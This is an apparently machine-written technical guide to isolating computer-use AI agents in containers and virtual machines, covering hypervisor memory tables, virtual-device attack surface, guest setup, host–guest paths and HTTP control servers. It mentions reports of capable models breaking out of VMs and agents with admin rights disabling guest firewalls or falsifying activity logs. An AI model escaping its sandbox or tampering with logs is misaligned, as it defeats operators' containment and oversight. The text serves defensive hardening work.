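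Nagashima warns against reading such a comparison as a security ranking, because the boundary around an agent doesn't determine what the agent can do inside it. An agent with few permissions in an ordinary account may be less dangerous than one with full control of a VM that contains the company's passwords. None of these options protects credentials that the operator gives the agent, or restricts the agent's network access unless the operator sets that up.

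A separate user account on the host is the simplest option. If the permissions are right, the agent can't delete the user's files, but it also can't install most system software, which requires administrator rights. If the operator grants those rights without restriction, the agent can read and change everything, including the user's files. This tradeoff is a serious problem for a coding agent that must install a compiler, but it may not matter for an agent that only fills in forms.

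A container restricts processes more thoroughly. The kernel gives them their own set of files, processes and network connections, and it can block some system calls. But the calls it allows run in the host's own kernel, where a flaw can let a process escape its container. Operators can also weaken the boundary, for example by giving a container access to the program that manages the host's containers.

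A Linux container uses the host's Linux kernel, so it can't run Windows by itself. This is partly why Xie and colleagues preferred VMs to Docker for *OSWorld*. Huang and colleagues add that containers often fail to capture the whole state of a desktop, including its windows, browser profiles and background services. A container with a single browser avoids most of these problems, and Google's hosted sandbox is this kind of container.

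MicroVMs give each guest its own kernel but leave out most of the virtual hardware. According to Nagashima, Docker Sandboxes uses them to give coding agents administrator rights while keeping the agents safely separated from the host. Huang and colleagues note that microVMs are not optimised for rich desktop use, so they suit an agent that mainly types commands better than one that works from screenshots.

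Nagashima chose full VMs for KVM-Agent, which gives the agent a complete Ubuntu desktop and unrestricted administrator rights within it. The user keeps control of the host and can replace the guest. Each project is meant to have at least one VM of its own, so that a mistake in one project cannot destroy another, but the software doesn't enforce this.

### How a VM keeps the guest out of the host's memory

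A VM can make it reasonable to give an agent administrator rights. Modern processors have hardware virtualization features that isolate even the VM's kernel from the host. On a Linux host, KVM is the part of the kernel that uses these features, and a program called QEMU supplies the VM's virtual hardware.

The process works roughly like this:

1. The hypervisor sets aside some of the host's memory for the guest, say 4 gigabytes. It writes a table that matches each address in the guest's supposed physical memory to a location in the reserved area.
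2. The hypervisor switches the processor into a special guest mode. The guest's programs and kernel then run directly on the processor, at close to normal speed.
3. When a program in the guest uses a memory address *v*, the processor looks it up twice. A table *g*, which the guest's kernel controls, turns *v* into an address *p* = *g*(*v*) in the guest's supposed physical memory. The hypervisor's table *h* then turns *p* into the real location *m* = *h*(*p*).
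4. If *h* has no entry for *p*, the processor stops the guest and hands control back to the hypervisor. The same happens when the guest attempts certain privileged operations.
5. The hypervisor deals with the request and resumes the guest, or shuts it down.

The real location is always *m* = *h*(*g*(*v*)). An agent with administrator rights can put anything in *g*, but it cannot edit *h*. If *h* maps only to locations in the reserved 4 gigabytes, the guest has no address for the host's other memory, whatever *g* contains.

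A container's processes use memory tables that the host's kernel manages, with no second table outside that kernel's control. If an agent gains control of the host's kernel, it can change the tables and reach anything on the host. In a VM, an agent that takes over the guest's kernel controls only the guest.

### Why virtual devices are the exposed part

Besides memory and a processor, a guest needs a disk, a network connection and, for a computer-use agent, a screen. These are usually programs that imitate real devices, and much of their code runs on the host.

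For example, when the guest saves a file, its kernel prepares a request to write data to the disk. Control passes from the guest to the hypervisor, and QEMU reads the request. QEMU then writes the data to the virtual disk's file on the host.

QEMU must be able to read and write things on the host that the guest can't, and it must process requests whose contents the guest chose. If one of QEMU's virtual devices mishandles a malformed request, the guest may be able to make QEMU do something its developers never intended. The memory tables can't prevent this, because QEMU runs on the host's side of the boundary.

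Every additional virtual device adds code that has to handle requests from the guest correctly, which is why security specialists call virtual devices "attack surface". Connecting a physical device directly to the guest opens another path to the host. KVM-Agent avoids doing this and also leaves out folders shared with the host.

The separation a VM provides therefore depends on a good deal of software outside it. Nagashima assumes that an agent may run any command in the guest, including as administrator, and that everything in the guest is exposed. KVM-Agent's isolation then depends on the user, the physical machine, its firmware (the low-level software built into it), the host's kernel, KVM, QEMU and the administration tools. If any of these has a serious fault, the separation may fail. Nagashima also leaves open the risk of side channels, which are leaks through shared hardware. For example,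 one program may learn something about another from how long an operation takes.

These assumptions seem reasonable for a research group worried about accidents, but less so for a company that runs unknown agents beside valuable secrets.

### Start-up time and memory

A VM needs more resources than a container, mainly because it needs memory for a second operating system. MicroVMs keep this overhead small. Amazon built one such system, Firecracker, to run many short jobs on shared servers. Its specification allows at most 125 milliseconds before the guest's first program starts, and about 5 megabytes of memory for a small guest on top of what the guest itself uses. A full desktop takes longer to start because it must also load a graphical interface and applications.

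OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for developers come with 1, 4 or 16 gigabytes of memory, with 4 as the default, which gives a rough idea of how much an agent's environment needs. A laptop with 16 gigabytes could run two guests of the default size and keep half its memory for the user. Running ten at once would require a larger computer or a hosting service.

Start-up time matters little for a two-hour job in one VM, but it matters much more if the operator wants the agent to try several approaches from the same starting point, each in a fresh copy of the desktop. Huang and colleagues found that copying a KVM guest took up to 4.9 times as long as copying a desktop with their own container-based system. With KVM, waiting for the AI model made up less than half of the total time. An agent that stays in one guest doesn't need these copies, so the result isn't a reason to avoid VMs for ordinary work.

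Running an agent in a VM can also make it harder for a company to monitor. Many companies install security software that watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers. According to Anthropic, this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's local VM, because the VM is isolated from it by design. The company therefore needs another way to record what the agent does.

### Whether a VM eliminates the risk to the user's files

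*InfantAgent-Next* (Lei, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes a very strong claim for VMs. The paper presents an open-source agent that works on its own "dedicated computer", and says that running the agent in an isolated VM prevents direct access to the user's computer, "thus eliminating the risk of modifying or deleting critical files".

It isn't entirely clear that this dedicated computer is a VM. Lei and colleagues describe a set-up that starts with building a Docker image, which is normally a template for a container. Developers do sometimes run a VM inside a container, so calling it a VM may be right. But if the agent shares the host's kernel, it is less isolated than it would be in a VM. Operators who install a tool like this should check whether the agent shares the host's kernel.

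If the agent runs in a true VM that shares no folders with the host, the risk depends on where the user keeps their files.

Files that exist only on the host are very safe from the agent's ordinary mistakes, though not from every flaw in the hypervisor. The agent could still use up the host's disk space, because a virtual disk often starts small and grows as the guest writes to it. Nagashima lists this as a remaining risk in KVM-Agent. Filling the disk would not normally delete the user's existing files, but it could stop other programs from saving new ones.

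Files that the user copies into the guest are less safe, because the agent can ruin the copies and the user can then overwrite the originals with them. Keeping the originals until someone has checked the new versions prevents this but takes a little more time.

A VM may do little to protect files in a synchronised cloud folder. Baude, the law professor, kept his notes in Dropbox. If he had run the agent in a VM but signed in to Dropbox there, the deletion could have spread from the VM to his Dropbox account and then to his laptop, even with the hypervisor working perfectly.

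A VM greatly reduces the risk to files that stay on the host. Lei and colleagues go too far in describing this as "eliminating" the risk, even for those files, and their claim is wrong for critical files that the agent needs for its work.

### What to do about a boundary that can fail

The security company Trail of Bits found in testing that capable models can break out of off-the-shelf VMs (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*).

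This result is serious, but how much it matters depends on the agent. Trail of Bits tested GPT 5.6-Cyber, and its conclusion was about agents with strong hacking abilities. In the five accidents on real systems compared earlier, the agents caused damage with access they already had. An agent that misreads a folder name is very unlikely to break through a hypervisor by accident. A VM therefore still protects well against mistakes, but less well against a skilled model that is trying to get out, whether on its own initiative or at an attacker's direction.

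One response is to give the guest fewer virtual devices. An agent that edits spreadsheets doesn't need a sound card, and few agents need a direct connection to the host's graphics hardware. KVM-Agent's design partly follows this principle, although Nagashima keeps a shared clipboard to make signing in to services easier. Computer-use agents still need a display, and Trail of Bits counts even that as additional attack surface.

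Operators should also promptly install security updates for the hypervisor and the host's kernel. Once developers publish a fix, attackers can learn about the flaw from it, so an unpatched host becomes easier to attack. Nagashima counts this maintenance among the drawbacks of using VMs. Updates can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported yet, and a sufficiently capable model might find one.

Separate hardware is more dependable. If the agent has a whole computer to itself, there is no guest-to-host boundary to break, and the user's files are on a different machine. An old laptop may be enough, but the operator must be able to reinstall its operating system from outside, because an agent with full control could interfere with any recovery tools on the laptop. Nagashima also stresses that a separate machine doesn't protect the passwords on it or limit its network access. If the laptop is on the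 home network, the agent may still be able to reach the user's other devices.

A hosted machine offers some of the same protection. An agent that breaks out of a VM on a rented server reaches the provider's computer and perhaps other customers' data, but not the user's disk. The provider bears much of the risk and can afford specialists to manage it. The user loses this protection if the agent is also connected to their real desktop, as it is with Cowork's computer use.

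An operator can also run a VM on a spare computer. Snapshots of the VM make ordinary mistakes easy to undo, and if the agent escapes the VM, the computer it reaches holds nothing important. This setup is probably excessive for filing expense claims, where a local VM containing only the receipts should be enough, but it seems like the minimum for an agent with strong hacking abilities.

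## Preparing the guest machine and closing its paths to the host

A new VM starts with an empty disk, so someone has to install an operating system, create an account for the agent and add the applications it needs. Some convenient setup choices also give the guest a way to reach the host.

Two published set-ups have different purposes. *Server setup* explains how to build a guest for the *OSWorld* benchmark, where every test must start from the same desktop. KVM-Agent, Nagashima's tool for coding agents, builds guests for real research projects and is designed for the possibility that an attacker takes over the whole guest. Both give the agent administrator rights.

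### The operating-system image

KVM-Agent starts from Ubuntu's own image, a file that holds the contents of a disk, usually with an operating system already on it. The set-up program calculates the download's checksum and compares it with the signed one Ubuntu published. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The signature shows that the published checksum came from Ubuntu.

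This check doesn't cover the software the set-up program installs afterwards. KVM-Agent records version numbers to help diagnose faults, but other developers keep updating their installers, so two guests built a month apart won't be identical.

OSWorld's users can install Ubuntu themselves or download a finished image, which is quicker but harder to inspect. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-Lite* that the image comes with no build recipe, so they had to reverse engineer its applications and settings. Few operators would do that much work to inspect a download. The researchers then rebuilt the desktop as a container and tested 13 models on both versions. The scores differed by 2.7 percentage points on average, so they probably recovered most of what matters for the benchmark.

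A written recipe avoids the problem. Cua's *How sandboxes work* defines an image as a fixed description of the starting state, listing the operating system, packages, copied files and set-up commands. A reviewer can read the list in a few minutes.

The operator also has to keep the agent's changes out of the finished image. OSWorld's *Docker* instructions for customising an image start the VM so that it saves every change to the image file. This works for installing software, but if an agent ran this way, its mistakes would become part of every later guest. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents on macOS, each guest reads from a shared base image but writes its changes to a separate layer, which the software discards between tasks.

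### The account and its administrator rights

In OSWorld's guide, the username is `user` and the password is `password`. The account has administrator rights and logs in automatically when the guest starts. The benchmark's configuration files rely on these details, so anyone who changes the password must change the files too. KVM-Agent's guests don't require a password for administrator commands.

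A weak password therefore makes little difference to what the agent can do, but outsiders who can reach the guest over a network could try the published one. The guide's command for starting the remote display sets no password. These settings may be fine on an isolated test machine, but an operator who copies the guide for real work should change the published password and set one for the display.

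Giving the agent administrator rights in the guest lets it install and repair software without asking the user each time. This is acceptable because the user can replace a ruined guest from the host, where the agent has no account.

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, makes the same assumption for a microVM sandbox on Macs. The design treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whether prompt injection or the model's own error makes it act that way. On the host, the design protects only the running system and the files the user hasn't shared.

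Everything in the guest is still at risk, including the project's code, its data and any logged-in sessions. An agent with administrator rights can also switch off the guest's defences and erase or falsify its activity logs. Nagashima warns, for example, that such an agent can disable KVM-Agent's guest firewall, which blocks connections to local devices by default. Any restriction that must still work after an agent takes over the guest has to be outside the guest, such as on the host.

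### Applications, display and pop-ups

OSWorld's guide lists exact versions of most applications, such as LibreOffice 7.3.7.2 and GIMP 2.10.30, and some test scripts look for software at particular paths. KVM-Agent installs a desktop, development tools and several competing coding agents, so users can switch providers easily.

The guest's display needs more careful setup for an agent than for a person. OSWorld sets it to 1920 × 1080 pixels, and some of the benchmark's files assume that size. The screen size can also affect where a model clicks. In *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the model gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and a program converts each position (*x*, *y*) to the pixel (⌊*xW*/1000⌋, ⌊*yH*/1000⌋), where *W* and *H* are the screen's width and height. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, the position (500, 250) becomes the pixel (960, 270), halfway across and a quarter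 of the way down. If the program assumed that size but the guest's screen was really 1280 × 720, the click would land three quarters of the way across instead of halfway.

Keyboard settings can cause similar errors. *EvoCUA* (2026) describes a mapping fault in VMs that confuses `<` with `>`. EvoCUA's developers fixed the fault in their guest image. In a Linux shell, it could turn `sort < notes.txt`, which reads the file, into `sort > notes.txt`, which empties it.

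Builders of test guests also turn off anything that might interrupt the agent. OSWorld's guide turns off automatic suspend, screen blanking, the browser's password prompt and the prompt in the code editor VS Code that asks whether to trust a folder. It also suggests disabling automatic updates. On macOS, *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes granting screen recording and accessibility permissions, and suppressing updates, notifications and prompts from Gatekeeper, Apple's check on downloaded software.

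Turning off sleep does no harm. Trust prompts are safeguards, but they probably give little protection when the agent answers them, given how readily Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted the pop-ups in OS-BLIND. Updates, by contrast, fix security flaws without requiring a decision from the agent. A guest that exists for an hour can do without them, but a guest kept for months should have them on.

### Set-up data and the recovery key

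KVM-Agent passes the initial settings to a new guest on a temporary second disk. Once the guest is ready, the host cleans up in this order:

1. It checks that the installation and the required restart have finished.
2. It removes cached set-up data.
3. It confirms that the temporary disk is disconnected.
4. It deletes that disk.

Set-up files often contain account details the agent doesn't need, so this step is worth taking even in a guest that seems unimportant. OSWorld's guide has no equivalent step, but its password is public anyway.

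KVM-Agent also creates a recovery key for each guest, so the user can still log in and repair the desktop if the agent breaks it. The key works through SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer over an encrypted connection. The private part of the key stays on the host, and the matching part is stored in the guest. An agent with administrator rights could delete the guest's part, but the user could still replace the guest. One weak point is that the first recovery login accepts whatever identity the guest presents.

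### Processor, memory and disk

Published guests are about the size of a modest laptop. The table compares the macOS guest in *MacAgentBench* with three Ubuntu set-ups.

| Set-up | Processor cores | Memory | Virtual disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld guest measured by Zhou and colleagues | 4 | 4 GB | 31 GB (space taken) |
| *MacAgentBench* | 4 | 4 GB | 52 GB |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | 8 GB | 64 GB |
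| OSWorld, when customising an image | 8 | 8 GB | 64 GB |

The operator should assume that the guest will use all the memory allocated to it. Zhou and colleagues gave an OSWorld guest 4 GB and found that it occupied 3.8 GB while idle. Their container version occupied 0.6 GB. Virtualization has a smaller effect on speed. Nagashima cites a study in which the Linux kernel compiled under KVM at 95.9% of the bare machine's speed.

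Limits on memory and processor cores stop a runaway program in the guest from using up the host's resources. A disk limit is less dependable because it can exceed the host's free space. On a laptop with 40 GB free, a growing virtual disk with a 64 GB limit can fill the host before it reaches that limit. Sharing one image between several guests saves space, but the savings shrink as the guests write data. In *MacAgentBench*, each guest initially needs about 1 GB beyond the shared 52 GB image, and that amount grows as the agent writes more.

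KVM-Agent also has no comprehensive limits on disk activity or network bandwidth, so a busy guest may still slow the host. Limits on the VM do not restrict what an agent spends on paid online services.

### Paths between the guest and the host

The hypervisor separates the two systems, but operators often add connections between them for convenience.

| Path | What it is for | What it exposes | What KVM-Agent does |
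|---|---|---|---|
| Shared folder | Passing files in both directions | The host's real files in that folder | Shares no folders |
| Clipboard | Copying text between the two systems | Text the user copies on the host | Keeps it |
| Container socket | Letting the guest start containers on the host | The host's container manager, which often has administrator rights | Provides none |
| Attached device | Giving the guest direct use of hardware, such as a graphics card | The device, and another route to the host | Attaches none |
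| Forwarded port | Letting programs outside the guest connect to a service inside it | That service, to anyone who can reach the port | Uses SSH for logging in, with remote access optional |

Shared folders deserve the most attention because a VM tool may create one automatically. metachris.dev's *Safe Yolo Mode* (2026) compares two tools, Lima and libvirt. Lima shares the user's home folder by default, which the guide labels "dangerous". The agent could then at least read most of what the user would want to keep from it. KVM-Agent uses libvirt, which shares nothing until the user sets up a shared folder.

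Responses to Prasakis's informal survey of 80 people suggest that users find it cumbersome to move files in and out of sandboxes, which is an understandable reason to share folders. If a job needs a shared folder, using one that contains only copies limits the damage.

A guest rarely needs the host's container socket, because it can run its own containers. OSWorld's setup tutorial installs Docker inside the guest, where a mistake affects only the guest. Going without attached devices has a clearer drawback. KVM-Agent's users can run an AI model inside the guest only on the processor, which is slow for large models. *EvoCUA* went further and disabled non-essential virtual devices.

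Like OSWorld, Liu and colleagues run the VM inside a Docker container and give the container access to `/dev/kvm`, the host's virtualization device. QEMU needs this access to run the guest at close to normal speed. It may not be clear to a reviewer that only the container, and not the agent's guest, is given this device.

Forwarded ports mainly expose the guest to other people. The setup in OSWorld's guide forwards five, including one for the control server, one for controlling Chrome and two for viewing the desktop. Someone who reached the Chrome port could use any account the browser was signed in to. By default, Docker makes forwarded ports available on all of the host's network addresses, so other computers on the same network may be able to connect unless the operator restricts access to the ports. KVM-Agent has less need for such ports because the coding agent runs in the guest. It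 also disables SSH-agent forwarding, which would let programs in the guest use the host's login keys.

Nagashima keeps clipboard sharing on because it helps users sign in without typing their passwords in the guest. The agent's program displays a web address, which the user copies into a browser on the host to sign in. The guest then receives an access token, which an attacker could still steal.

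A shared clipboard may let the guest read whatever the user copies on the host, such as a password from a password manager or a paragraph from a confidential letter. Users also need to check text from the guest before pasting it into the host, especially into a terminal.

Nagashima considers this a fair trade, and for a small research group it probably is. But signing in takes a minute or two, while the clipboard is exposed for the whole session. An operator with more to lose could turn sharing on for the sign-in and off afterwards, preferably in the VM's settings on the host. According to the Fedora Project's *Copy/paste between host and guest and other virtual machine agent features*, copying under KVM depends on a helper program in the guest, and an agent with administrator rights could restart that program.

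### A checklist for reviewers

The items on the display and ports come from OSWorld, the item on the written description comes from Cua, and the rest come from Nagashima.

- The operating-system image matches its publisher's signed checksums.
- A written description lists the guest's packages, copied files and set-up commands.
- The guest contains one project only.
- Important data has a backup outside the guest.
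- The temporary set-up disk and cached set-up data are gone.
- Each guest has its own recovery key, and the private part is on the host.
- Account passwords, passkeys and administrative browser sessions are outside the guest.
- The screen has the resolution that the control software expects, and automatic suspend is off.
- Memory, processor and disk limits are in place, and the host has room for the virtual disk to grow.
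- The guest has no shared host folders, host container sockets or attached physical devices.
- SSH-agent forwarding is off.
- Every open port belongs to a service that the set-up needs.
- If the clipboard is on, the user knows that the guest may read it.
- Any network restriction that must survive a takeover of the guest operates from outside it.

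## How an HTTP control layer carries actions into the guest

A finished guest needs one deliberate opening so the agent's clicks can get in and screenshots can get out. In OSWorld and several similar set-ups, a small web server inside the guest, the control server, provides this opening. A program on the host sends it requests over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch webpages, and the server carries them out. The control server and the host program together make up the control layer.

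### One click from start to finish

Suppose Claude is operating an OSWorld guest and is about to press a Save button. (OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation* lists Anthropic's action format among the three the software accepts.) The guest's screen is 1512 by 982 pixels, and the host program has already sent Claude a scaled-down screenshot.

1. The model outputs a request for `left_click` at the position (640, 400) in the image.
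2. The host program converts the position to the real screen and writes an instruction for the guest, such as the Python line `pyautogui.click(727, 454)`.
3. The program sends the instruction to the guest in an HTTP request. OSWorld uses port 5000 for this (a port is a number that directs network traffic to one particular program on a machine).
4. The control server, which OSWorld starts whenever the guest boots, receives the request and runs the line.
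5. PyAutoGUI, a library that imitates a mouse and keyboard, asks the guest's display system for a click at that point. The guest's operating system delivers the click to whatever window is there.
6. The control server replies with any output and error messages.
7. The host program waits briefly, requests a screenshot, shrinks it and sends it to the model along with the result of the click.

The reply in step 6 only means that the line ran, so the agent still has to judge success from the screenshot.

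The pause in step 7 gives the screen time to update. OSWorld warns that after too short a pause, the agent may see the screen as it was before the action took effect. An agent that sees an unchanged order form may press Submit again and place the order twice. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs materials-science software in a Windows VM, waits three seconds. Over 318 tool calls, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 in *OSWorld 2.0*, three-second pauses would add up to about 16 minutes, so operators will be tempted to shorten them. A longer pause doesn't help if the screen never stops changing. *OSWorld 2.0* deliberately includes tasks where the screen changes between the agent's observation and its next action.

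Replies can get lost too. If the connection drops after step 3, the host program can't tell whether the click happened. Requesting another screenshot is harmless, but repeating a click on a Pay button might submit the payment twice. It is safer for the host program to request a new screenshot and show it to the model before the model tries again.

### What the control server can do

Scale, a company that supplies training data and test environments for AI, runs desktops that use OSWorld's interface. Scale's *API Reference Overview* lists five functions, each with its own address on the server:

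| Address | HTTP method | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| `/execute` | POST | Runs a command in the guest |
| `/screenshot` | GET | Captures the screen |
| `/accessibility` | GET | Returns the accessibility tree |
| `/file` | POST | Sends a file from the guest to the caller |
| `/platform` | GET | Reports which operating system the guest runs |

To list the files in a folder, the host program sends `{"command": ["ls", "-la", "/home/user"], "shell": false}` to `/execute`. In Scale's example, the reply contains the command's normal output, its error output and an exit code, where 0 means success. The host can also send a click this way, as a command that starts Python and passes it the PyAutoGUI line. Wu and colleagues use such commands to prepare some of their tasks.

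A task's files also have to get into the guest. OSWorld (Xie et al.) first downloads them to the host, then uploads them to the VM over a local network connection.

An accessibility tree is a structured description of what is on the screen, which the operating system or browser produces for assistive tools such as screen readers. Each entry gives an element's kind (such as a button or checkbox), its current state and often its position. In an example from OSWorld's set-up guide, a line of text in an email program is at (1525, 169) and is 327 pixels wide and 21 high. A program can calculate from these numbers that the line's centre is near (1688, 179), without estimating it from a picture.

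The tree can also supply the name of the thing under the pointer, such as a button called Delete, which can't be learned from coordinates alone. Xie and colleagues score some email tasks in a similar way, using a script that reads the draft from the tree so the agent doesn't have to send the message.

Reading the accessibility tree is slow. OSWorld reports that it takes around 10 seconds on average and several minutes for some software, and its developers hope to phase the feature out. The tree's quality also depends on the labels that each application's developers provided. Wu and colleagues used only screenshots because older scientific programs often have incomplete accessibility information or none.

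### Converting coordinates

The click in the example needed converting because the model saw a smaller picture than the real screen. Anthropic limits the size of the images its models accept. Its newest computer-use tools reject a screenshot that is too large, so the host program has to shrink it first. For a screen *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, Anthropic's sample code multiplies both dimensions by

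*s* = min(1, 1568 / max(*W*, *H*), √(1,150,000 / (*W* × *H*)))

The second term limits the longer side to 1,568 pixels, and the third limits the whole image to 1.15 million pixels. A 1512 × 982 screen is narrow enough, but it has about 1.48 million pixels. So *s* = √(1,150,000 / 1,484,784) ≈ 0.88, and the image is scaled to 1330 × 864.

The model gives positions in the image's pixels, and the host program divides them by *s* to convert them to screen coordinates. The click at (640, 400) becomes (640 / 0.88, 400 / 0.88), or about (727, 454).

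A program that skips the division clicks at (640, 400) on the real screen, which is 87 pixels too far left and 54 too high. The error grows towards the bottom right and reaches about 180 pixels at the right edge, which is wider than most buttons. In a dialog box that offers Save next to Don't Save, the program could easily click the wrong one.

Anthropic suggests checking that coordinates fall within the display before clicking. On a 1330-pixel-wide image, this check rejects a click at (1600, 400), but it allows a click anywhere on the screen, including on the Don't Save button.

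Mixing two coordinate systems causes similar trouble. In MatToolBench, the mouse-move command takes fractions of the screen, so (0.5, 0.5) is the middle, while the drag command takes pixels. Wu and colleagues report that models commonly confuse the two. A drag to (0.5, 0.5) therefore goes to the top-left corner of the screen. In a file manager, a misplaced drag can move a file into the wrong folder.

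Zooming can cause coordinate errors even when there is only one coordinate system. Anthropic's `zoom` tool returns an enlarged part of the screen, but Claude still gives the coordinates of its next action in pixels of the full screenshot. A program that reads them as coordinates in the enlarged image will click in the wrong place.

*VisualSkill* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026), a paper on illustrated instructions for agents, uses a tool server that does all the scaling, so the agent never needs to know the real resolution. This seems like the best arrangement, because the arithmetic can go wrong in only one place.

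### Code strings and fixed actions

The control layer also needs a format for actions. Some set-ups accept a string of program code, and others accept only requests from a fixed list.

OSWorld's default action format is Python code. The agent must write valid PyAutoGUI calls but can put them inside loops and other program structures. To tick 40 evenly spaced checkboxes, it can write one short loop that clicks every 25 pixels down the page, whereas with a fixed list of actions it would need 40 separate clicks.

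Code also needs little explanation in a model's prompt. Xie and colleagues preferred PyAutoGUI partly because a format of their own would have needed a longer description. By comparison, Anthropic's 17 tools add about 4,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process and developers pay for) to each request.

Wu and colleagues also send Python strings over HTTP. Their control server passes each string to `exec()`, which runs it as Python code. The strings are supposed to call methods of an object named `computer`, which control the mouse, keyboard, clipboard, programs and windows. These methods make the model's job easier, but they don't limit the code, which can also call Python's standard functions, including ones that delete files.

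OSWorld's alternative format, `computer_13`, has 13 kinds of action, each with its own parameters. Xie and colleagues made it for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A short list of possible actions makes this learning easier.

| Interface | What the agent sends | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, default | Any valid PyAutoGUI code | Screen pixels |
| MatToolBench | Python code that uses the `computer` object | Fractions of the screen for moving, pixels for dragging |
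| OSWorld, `computer_13` | One of 13 actions, or a signal to wait, give up or finish | Screen pixels |
| Anthropic | One or more of 17 tools | Screenshot pixels |
| VisualSkill | One of 11 actions | Screenshot pixels, which the server rescales |

Fixed actions are much easier to check. If the agent requests `left_click` with two numbers, a program can confirm that the action is on the list and that the numbers are in range. It can refuse everything else. The developer can also withhold individual tools from the model.

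To check a code string, the checking program would have to predict what the code will do, and no method can do this for every possible program. Accepting only a few simple forms, such as a single click with two numbers, would work, but it would reduce the code string to a fixed list of actions written as code.

A fixed list still restricts the agent less than it appears to, because the `type` and `key` tools can enter any command the account is allowed to run if a terminal window has the keyboard focus. Many agents also get a shell tool, as in Anthropic's first code example. E2B, which rents out desktops for agents, offers a function for terminal commands as well as functions for clicking and scrolling. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a server inside the OSWorld VM performs the clicks, and another part of the agent runs shell commands in the same VM.

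For office work, a fixed tool list with no shell seems the better default. The operator can review each click as a separate log entry, and a form-filling agent rarely needs a command line. Code strings make more sense in disposable test guests, where one loop can replace dozens of requests and a mistake only means restarting the guest.

Removing the shell tool from the model's list does not remove `/execute` from the control server, so the host program should write each instruction itself from the action's name and numbers, and never pass along code that the model wrote. Hugging Face's *ScreenEnv* (2025) is a library for running agents' desktops in containers. In code that a reader quotes below the announcement, a click is instead a request to its own address, `/left_click`, with the coordinates attached. A server built this way could leave out command execution, but ScreenEnv also offers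 terminal access.

Either format can be mistranslated. Anthropic's current `key` tool takes an optional repeat count of up to 100. A host program written for an earlier version might ignore the count, press Tab once instead of four times, and type the next text into the wrong box. MatToolBench's typing function suits only short plain text, and Wu and colleagues recommend the clipboard for long or accented text. If the guest shares its clipboard with the host, this would presumably overwrite whatever the user had last copied.

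### Batches and the first failure

Batches like the one in the notes.txt example save time because the host program doesn't have to wait for the model between steps. The best run in the original *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, by Claude Opus 4.8, used batches.

A model might ask to click the Amount box, type "250", click Submit and take a screenshot. If the first click fails, the program has to stop there, or it would submit the form without the right amount.

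Anthropic tells developers to answer every request in the batch, even after one fails. The failed click gets a short error message describing the problem. The remaining three each get the same fixed message that the program did not execute them. The model can then see where the batch stopped and make a new plan. Anthropic's servers reject an answer that leaves out any of the requests, so a program that mistakenly reads only the first request fails at its next call. This is better than silently dropping the rest.

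Stopping a batch doesn't undo the actions that have already run, so if the screenshot at the end fails, a form submitted earlier in the batch stays submitted. One batch can complete an entire purchase, so Anthropic advises programs that ask a person for approval to ask before each action. Developers can also turn batches off so that the model requests at most one action at a time. This makes the agent slower, but seems worth it when many of the clicks affect outside services.

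### Separating management from interaction

Scale's *Desktop Environment API* has one layer for managing VMs and another for acting inside them. The control plane, on port 3000, creates, resets and closes VMs and sets up their tasks. It can also list active VMs, run the agent loop and score the result. The data plane, on port 5000, is the control server inside each VM, with the five functions listed earlier.

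With this split, a host program that only needs to click and take screenshots doesn't need access to the management functions. If someone gains unauthorized use of its connection to the data plane, the damage is limited to one guest and whatever that guest can reach. Someone with access to the control plane could close every VM on the service. Operators should also block guests from connecting to port 3000, because an agent in one guest might otherwise be able to reset another.

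Jiang and colleagues run the agent program in one container and the desktop applications it operates in another. An HTTP bridge forwards each action to the desktop container. The desktop side also counts the clicks, keystrokes and other actions that change something, and enforces a limit on them. Screenshots don't count toward the limit, so the agent has no reason to take fewer of them.

This arrangement keeps the agent program, and presumably the key it uses to call the AI model, off the desktop where the agent opens webpages and documents. Anthropic's reference implementation is simpler and runs the agent loop, the applications and the display in a single container. That is convenient for a demonstration, but a hostile program that took over the desktop would be in the same container as the agent loop and its records.

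Two containers still isolate the agent less well than a VM does. MatToolBench runs its agent program and screenshot capture in a Linux container, and its control server and applications in a Windows VM inside that container.

### What the control layer confines

The model has no connection of its own to the guest or the host, so the operator can stop the agent by stopping the host program. But a command already running in the guest may continue.

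The control server runs in the guest, so the agent's commands take effect there. For example, a command to delete the Documents folder deletes the guest's Documents folder. But PyAutoGUI moves the mouse of whichever computer it runs on, so a developer who mistakenly calls it from the host program will send the agent's clicks to the user's real desktop.

HTTP only carries messages and provides no isolation. A control server would work equally well on the user's own laptop without a VM. *Accessing the Antigravity desktop app from mobile*, a forum post about running Google's coding tool on a server, describes a similar set-up, and the poster warns that anyone who reaches the server can read files and run commands on the host. With a VM, the hypervisor prevents this access to the host. Scale requires VMs instead of containers for its desktops because it wants strong isolation around untrusted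 applications.

Anyone who can send requests to an endpoint that runs code can do anything in the guest that the server's account is allowed to do. OSWorld's standard account has administrator rights, so if the control server runs under it, a request to the server can change anything in the guest.

Scale's `shell` setting, shown earlier, limits this only slightly. By default it is off, and the server starts the named program directly and treats everything else as plain text. This prevents a stray `>` from emptying a file, which could happen in the `sort` example from the keyboard fault in EvoCUA's guests. But the caller can still run any program in the guest, including one that deletes files.

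OpenAI warns that running arbitrary shell commands can be dangerous, and advises developers to sandbox them, allow or block specific commands where possible, and keep a log. A control server in a VM already runs commands in a sandbox. The filter that allows or blocks commands belongs in the host program, like any other restriction that has to survive a takeover of the guest.

The host program also has to handle the guest's replies. An attacker who has taken over the guest can choose the contents of every reply, so the host program should treat replies as data and never run any part of them as commands.

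### Ports and passwords

Anyone who finds a control port that accepts connections from anywhere can connect to it, unless there is some other protection. The same is true of the ports people use to watch the agent work. These usually use VNC, a protocol for viewing and operating a desktop over a network, so anyone who connects can often control the mouse and keyboard too.

| Port | Service | What an uninvited visitor could do |
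|---|---|---|
| 3000 | Scale's control plane | Create, reset or close VMs |
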